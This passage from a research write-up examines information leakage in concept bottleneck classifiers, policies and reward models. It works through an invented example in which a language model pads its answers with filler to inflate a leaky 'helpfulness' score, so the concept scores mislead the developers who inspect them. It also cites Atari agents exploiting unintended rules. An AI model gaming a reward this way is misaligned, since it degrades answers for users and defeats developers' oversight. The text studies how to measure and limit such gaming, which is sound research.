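Leakage may not be the only cause of the harm. Verghese and colleagues note that correcting one of several related concepts can produce a combination the predictor has never seen, even when the concept set is complete. They also used the noisy original bird labels, which had lowered accuracy when Zabounidis and colleagues supplied them as corrections to a bottleneck without a residual. Verghese and colleagues' bird models all had a residual, so the results don't separate the harm due to leakage from the harm due to bad labels.

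## Leakage when the output is a reward or an action

Researchers have measured leakage almost entirely in classifiers, on fixed sets of images or synthetic examples. No published study appears to have measured it in a concept bottleneck reward model, so any account of how these models leak is inferred from their design and from the classifier experiments. The one direct test for policies is in an appendix to Grupen's thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*.

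### The test in Clean Up

Grupen tested jointly trained agents that play Clean Up, the river-cleaning game. At every step, Grupen replaced all of each agent's concept estimates with the true values from the simulator. A sharp drop in reward would have suggested that the estimates held useful information besides the concepts. Over 100 test games with five random seeds, the average reward fell very slightly, a result shown only in a chart. Grupen concludes that some leakage may exist but that the agents mostly encode the true concepts.

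This is reasonable evidence that the agents did not need leaked information to do well in Clean Up. It is weaker evidence of how much information leaked, because a concept value can carry extra information that the predictor barely uses. The small drop might also have another cause, such as the predictor having adapted to the encoder's usual mistakes.

Grupen also trained policies in the simplest cooking game without letting the reward signal reach the concept encoder, which approximates sequential training. These policies earned about as much reward as the jointly trained ones. Grupen takes this as reassurance that joint training does not gain an unfair advantage by "hacking" the concept estimates. But if the concepts were already enough to play this game well, hiding extra information in them would have added little reward.

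The weight $\lambda$ on concept errors may be a bigger problem. The bottleneck policies matched ordinary ones when $\lambda$ was at most 0.5. Above 0.75 their reward fell, and at 5 or more it fell to zero in every cooking environment except the simplest, because the concept penalty outweighed the reward signal. In the coin-flip example, the hidden code stopped lowering the total loss only when $\lambda$ exceeded about 5.5. These thresholds are not directly comparable, since a reinforcement learning loss has a different scale from a classification loss, but a $\lambda$ high enough to discourage leakage may be too high for an agent to learn the task.

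Grupen also trained new agents without the concept for a teammate's orientation, which the cooking agents had relied on most. The new agents relied mainly on "has soup" instead. The experiment can't show whether "has soup" is a good cue in its own right or whether its value encoded some information about which way the teammate was facing.

### How extra information could reach a reward

CB-RM has real-valued concept scores and joint training, both of which encourage leakage in image classifiers. Unlike the concept labels in those classifiers, each CB-RM label compares two answers, so the concept penalty depends only on the difference between their scores. A "helpfulness" score has no upper limit, whereas a classifier's probability for "black wings" can't exceed 1.

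*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), a study of bird classifiers, describes a way for task information to enter such scores. The classifiers compare the image's feature vector $g(x)$ with a vector $v_i$ for each concept:

$$\text{score}_i = \|g(x)\|\,\|v_i\|\cos\theta_i.$$

A concept's score rises as the angle $\theta_i$ between the feature vector and the concept's direction shrinks. If the cosine is positive, the score also rises with the feature vector's magnitude. When the researchers gave all the vectors the same magnitude, task accuracy collapsed, and they concluded that magnitude had carried information about the species. Something similar could happen in CB-RM, which computes all its concept scores from one shared embedding. If the embeddings of preferred answers tend to have larger magnitudes, several scores could rise together for a reason that none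 of the concept names describes.

The prompt-dependent weights in CB-RM are another route for leakage, though a narrower one than they seem. Both answers in a comparison share a prompt and therefore the same weights, so if their concept scores are identical, they receive the same reward. But the weights still affect how much each score counts. For example, if the "readability" score happened to encode whether a program works, the model could learn to weight readability heavily on programming questions.

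In a conversation, the prompt for each new answer usually includes the policy's earlier answers. So the policy could in principle affect the weights on its own scores by steering the conversation towards subjects where the scores that are easiest to raise count most.

Leakage scores that examine only the concept values would miss information that reaches the output without passing through the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark study of concept bottleneck models, reports an extreme case in which a plain bottleneck model had a CTL score of 0.052 and a model called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM looked almost free of leakage because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Comparing a model's accuracy with the best accuracy possible from the true concepts doesn't help either. Kalampalikis and colleagues exempt models with side channels from that measure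 because such models can legitimately exceed that accuracy.

A residual layer is a much wider opening. CB-RM has none, but a builder who wanted more accurate preference predictions could add an unnamed term $\rho$:

$$r(x,a) = \sum_k w_k(x)\,c_k(x,a) + \rho(x,a).$$

Unlike the weights, $\rho$ depends on the answer, so it can reward any property of the answer. Sinha and Zhang describe one argument for adding such a term, that a bottleneck much smaller than the feature space forces extra information into the named concepts. However, such additions did not work reliably when Mahinpei and colleagues tried them.

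### An invented example with padded answers

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reward model's "helpfulness" score equals an answer's true helpfulness plus 0.002 per word, and that this score has a weight of 0.5 in the reward.

| Answer | Words | True helpfulness | "Helpfulness" score | Contribution to reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| B | 100 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
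| A with 500 words of filler | 800 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.30 |
| B with 700 words of filler | 800 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.95 |

A is more helpful than B and scores higher, so the model predicts the concept label correctly. It would get this pair wrong only if B were at least 350 words longer than A. If such pairs are rare in the test data, concept accuracy will be high.

The concept penalty may even encourage the bonus for length. Suppose the model turns a score gap into a probability with the function $\sigma$, as it does for preferences. When A is labeled more helpful, the penalty is 0.40 for the true gap of 0.7 and 0.29 for the inflated gap of 1.1. The bonus raises the penalty on pairs where the shorter answer is labeled more helpful, so training favors the bonus if the judge usually rates the longer answer as more helpful.

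Now a developer trains a language model on this reward. If the model learns to add 500 words of filler to answers like A, the concept score rises by 1.0 and the reward by 0.5, although the answers are no more helpful. Fifty words of filler raise the reward as much as a real improvement of 0.1 in helpfulness. The padded version of B, still a poor answer, gets a higher reward than the original A. A developer who checks the concept scores to see why the reward went up will find that the "helpfulness" score rose.

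### What optimisation does to a small leak

Reinforcement learning makes answers more likely if the reward model scores them highly, including answers that were rare when the developer tested the model. By contrast, the photographs in a bird classifier's ordinary test set stay the same whatever the classifier has learned, although people can craft images that fool it.

Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, adapt a related training method to image classifiers and restate a standard result about the penalty. If $\beta$ is its strength and $\pi_0$ is the original model, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty is

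$$\pi^*(a \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula shows how far the invented leak would go. Suppose the original model's answers average 300 words, with a standard deviation of 100 and a bell-shaped distribution, and length is unrelated to everything else in the reward. Each word adds 0.001 to the reward. The new lengths then have the same spread, with an average of

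$$300 + \frac{100^2 \times 0.001}{\beta} = 300 + \frac{10}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ the average length is 310 words, and nobody would notice. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is 400, and with $\beta = 0.02$ it is 800. The reward model is the same in all three cases. The harm depends on how hard the developer optimises against it, so testing the reward model alone cannot show how much harm to expect.

An average of 800 words is also five standard deviations above the old average. If the reward model was trained on answers of the original lengths, it has seen almost nothing like the new ones, and its other scores for them may be unreliable too. Ye and colleagues faced the same problem in games. When LICORICE had one round of concept labelling instead of several, the share of wrong concept values rose from 5% to 9% in DoorKey and from 5% to 14% in Boxing. These are ordinary concept errors, not a measure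 of leakage, but they show how quickly an encoder can go out of date.

In harder games, LICORICE also trains the final predictor with a penalty for departing from the previous policy, so that the labelled situations still resemble the ones the agent meets. A developer could similarly label in repeated rounds, collecting new labels on the language model's own answers and retraining the reward model. If the judge recognised the padding as unhelpful, retraining would shrink the bonus for length, though the policy might then learn to exploit some other leak.

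Leakage inside a policy's own bottleneck does a different kind of damage, because it misleads anyone who reads the concepts to understand the agent's actions or corrects them to change those actions. A code hidden in the concept values may still help the agent earn more reward by doing the task better.

### Where the case for benign leakage stops

Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of leakage is partly persuasive for rewards. A list of ten concepts will omit things people value, such as humour. A language model trained on those concepts alone earns no reward for being funny and may become duller as it is optimised for the ten scores. A residual that captured humour would help. The defence is strongest when the reward model only ranks existing answers, since those answers do not change in response to it.

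Espinosa Zarlenga extends the argument to steering in language models, where people strengthen or weaken a feature inside the network to change what it writes. The change can be well targeted even though the rest of the network keeps all its other information. Espinosa Zarlenga counts this as a form of benign leakage. But in steering a person chooses the change, while reinforcement learning makes whatever changes raise the reward.

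The two conditions for benign leakage, sufficiency and localization, both refer to a fixed distribution of data. Suppose people's choices in the training data depend on helpfulness and also slightly on length. A residual that encodes length satisfies sufficiency, because length is the only factor in those choices that the concepts leave out. If the "helpfulness" score contains only helpfulness, localization holds too. A policy trained on the sum of the concept-based reward and the residual will still pad its answers. Correcting every concept score by hand would not lower the reward for padding, because the corrections don't change the residual.

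Training also changes what the residual means. Longer answers may have been better on average when people wrote or chose them for other reasons, but once a policy adds words because they raise the reward, length is no longer evidence of quality.

A developer could limit the damage by restricting the residual to a narrow range, such as −0.1 to 0.1, so that no change to an answer could raise its reward by more than 0.2 through the residual. The reward model would then predict preferences less accurately. MixCEM's method, which shrinks the residual when the concept predictions are uncertain, looks less promising here. Filler might not make the encoder less confident, and if higher confidence lets more of a positive residual through, training would favor answers that keep the encoder confident.

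### Agents with exact concepts

An agent can go wrong even without a leaky encoder. The Atari agents of Delfosse and colleagues got object positions from the game's memory, yet they followed the opponent's paddle in Pong and punched monkeys in Kangaroo.

Kangaroo is the closer parallel to the padded answers, because the agents collected reward without doing what the game's designers intended. But a person inspecting the decision tree could see the rule for punching monkeys. In the invented example, the corresponding rule is to reward helpfulness, which appears to need no correction.

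A builder could also use formulas to calculate some properties of text exactly, such as the number of words or whether a program passes its tests, and these concepts could not leak. If the builder knew that the "helpfulness" score rose by 0.002 per word, a weight of −0.001 on an exact word count would cancel the resulting increase in reward. This would work only while the increase per word stayed constant. Like ArmoRM's subtraction of verbosity, it would leave any other unwanted information in the scores.

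### A test with a policy in the loop

To find out whether leakage matters for rewards, researchers could measure it in a reward model before and after training a policy against that model. The experiment would go roughly as follows:

1. Train several reward models on the same data with designs that should leak by different amounts, such as joint training, sequential training and hard concepts. Repeat each with several random seeds.
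2. Compute leakage scores on answers from the original language model.
3. Train copies of the language model against each reward model, with several values of $\beta$.
4. Ask people, or a judge that played no part in the training, to compare the old and new answers to the same prompts on each concept, without knowing which are which.
5. Compute the leakage scores again on the old answers, the new answers and both together.

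CB-RM's concept set is complete by construction, so conditional mutual information would be zero no matter how much the concept scores leaked. CTL and the LEAK score of Debole and colleagues could still detect some leakage. Debole and colleagues also mention an older check that measures how well concepts known to be irrelevant predict the output. For text, a researcher could test whether the "safety" score predicts which answer is preferred on harmless arithmetic questions.

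The fifth step has to combine the old and new answers because leakage scores computed separately on each set may not show a change between them. In the invented example with $\beta = 0.02$, answers vary in length by about 100 words both before and after training, so the separate leakage scores would be nearly the same even though the average "helpfulness" score had risen by 1.0. Leakage scores in bits also don't measure how much reward a policy could gain. If all the test answers had between 290 and 310 words, their scores would contain very little information about length, but 500 extra words would still add 1.0 to the score.

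The experiment therefore also needs a measure in units of reward. For each concept $k$, let $\Delta \hat c_k$ be the average rise in the predicted score and $\Delta c_k$ the rise that the independent comparisons support:

$$\text{inflation}_k = w_k\,(\Delta \hat c_k - \Delta c_k).$$

If the weights depend on the prompt, researchers would calculate this for each prompt and average the results. The Bradley-Terry formula can convert the comparisons into $\Delta c_k$. If judges choose the new answer half the time, $\Delta c_k$ is zero, and inflation in the example is $0.5 \times (1.0 - 0) = 0.5$.

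This measure could be unreliable if the judges also favour longer answers. Penaloza and colleagues report that wrong concept labels can reduce the performance of bottleneck classifiers by 25% in some cases. Here, biased labels would hide the effect under study. Researchers could check for this bias by asking each judge to compare some answers with padded copies of the same answers.

Inflation alone would not prove leakage, because a policy trained on any imperfect reward model tends to produce answers that the model overrates, even if the model's errors are random. It would be more informative to test whether reward models with higher initial leakage scores show more inflation after the same amount of optimisation. If they don't, the leakage scores developed for image classifiers are a poor guide to which reward models are safe to optimise.

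For policies, researchers could improve the Clean Up test with a technique from the same thesis. When Grupen changed the cooking agents' estimates of a teammate's orientation, the reward fell, but the agents might only have been reacting to unfamiliar numbers. Grupen therefore repeated the test with average values that the encoder had produced, and the reward still fell. In a leakage test, researchers could replace each estimate with the encoder's average output for the concept's *true* value, so that the predictor receives familiar numbers that depend only on the label. A drop in reward would not prove leakage, since averaging also removes legitimate uncertainty about the concept, but unfamiliar inputs would be a much less likely explanation.
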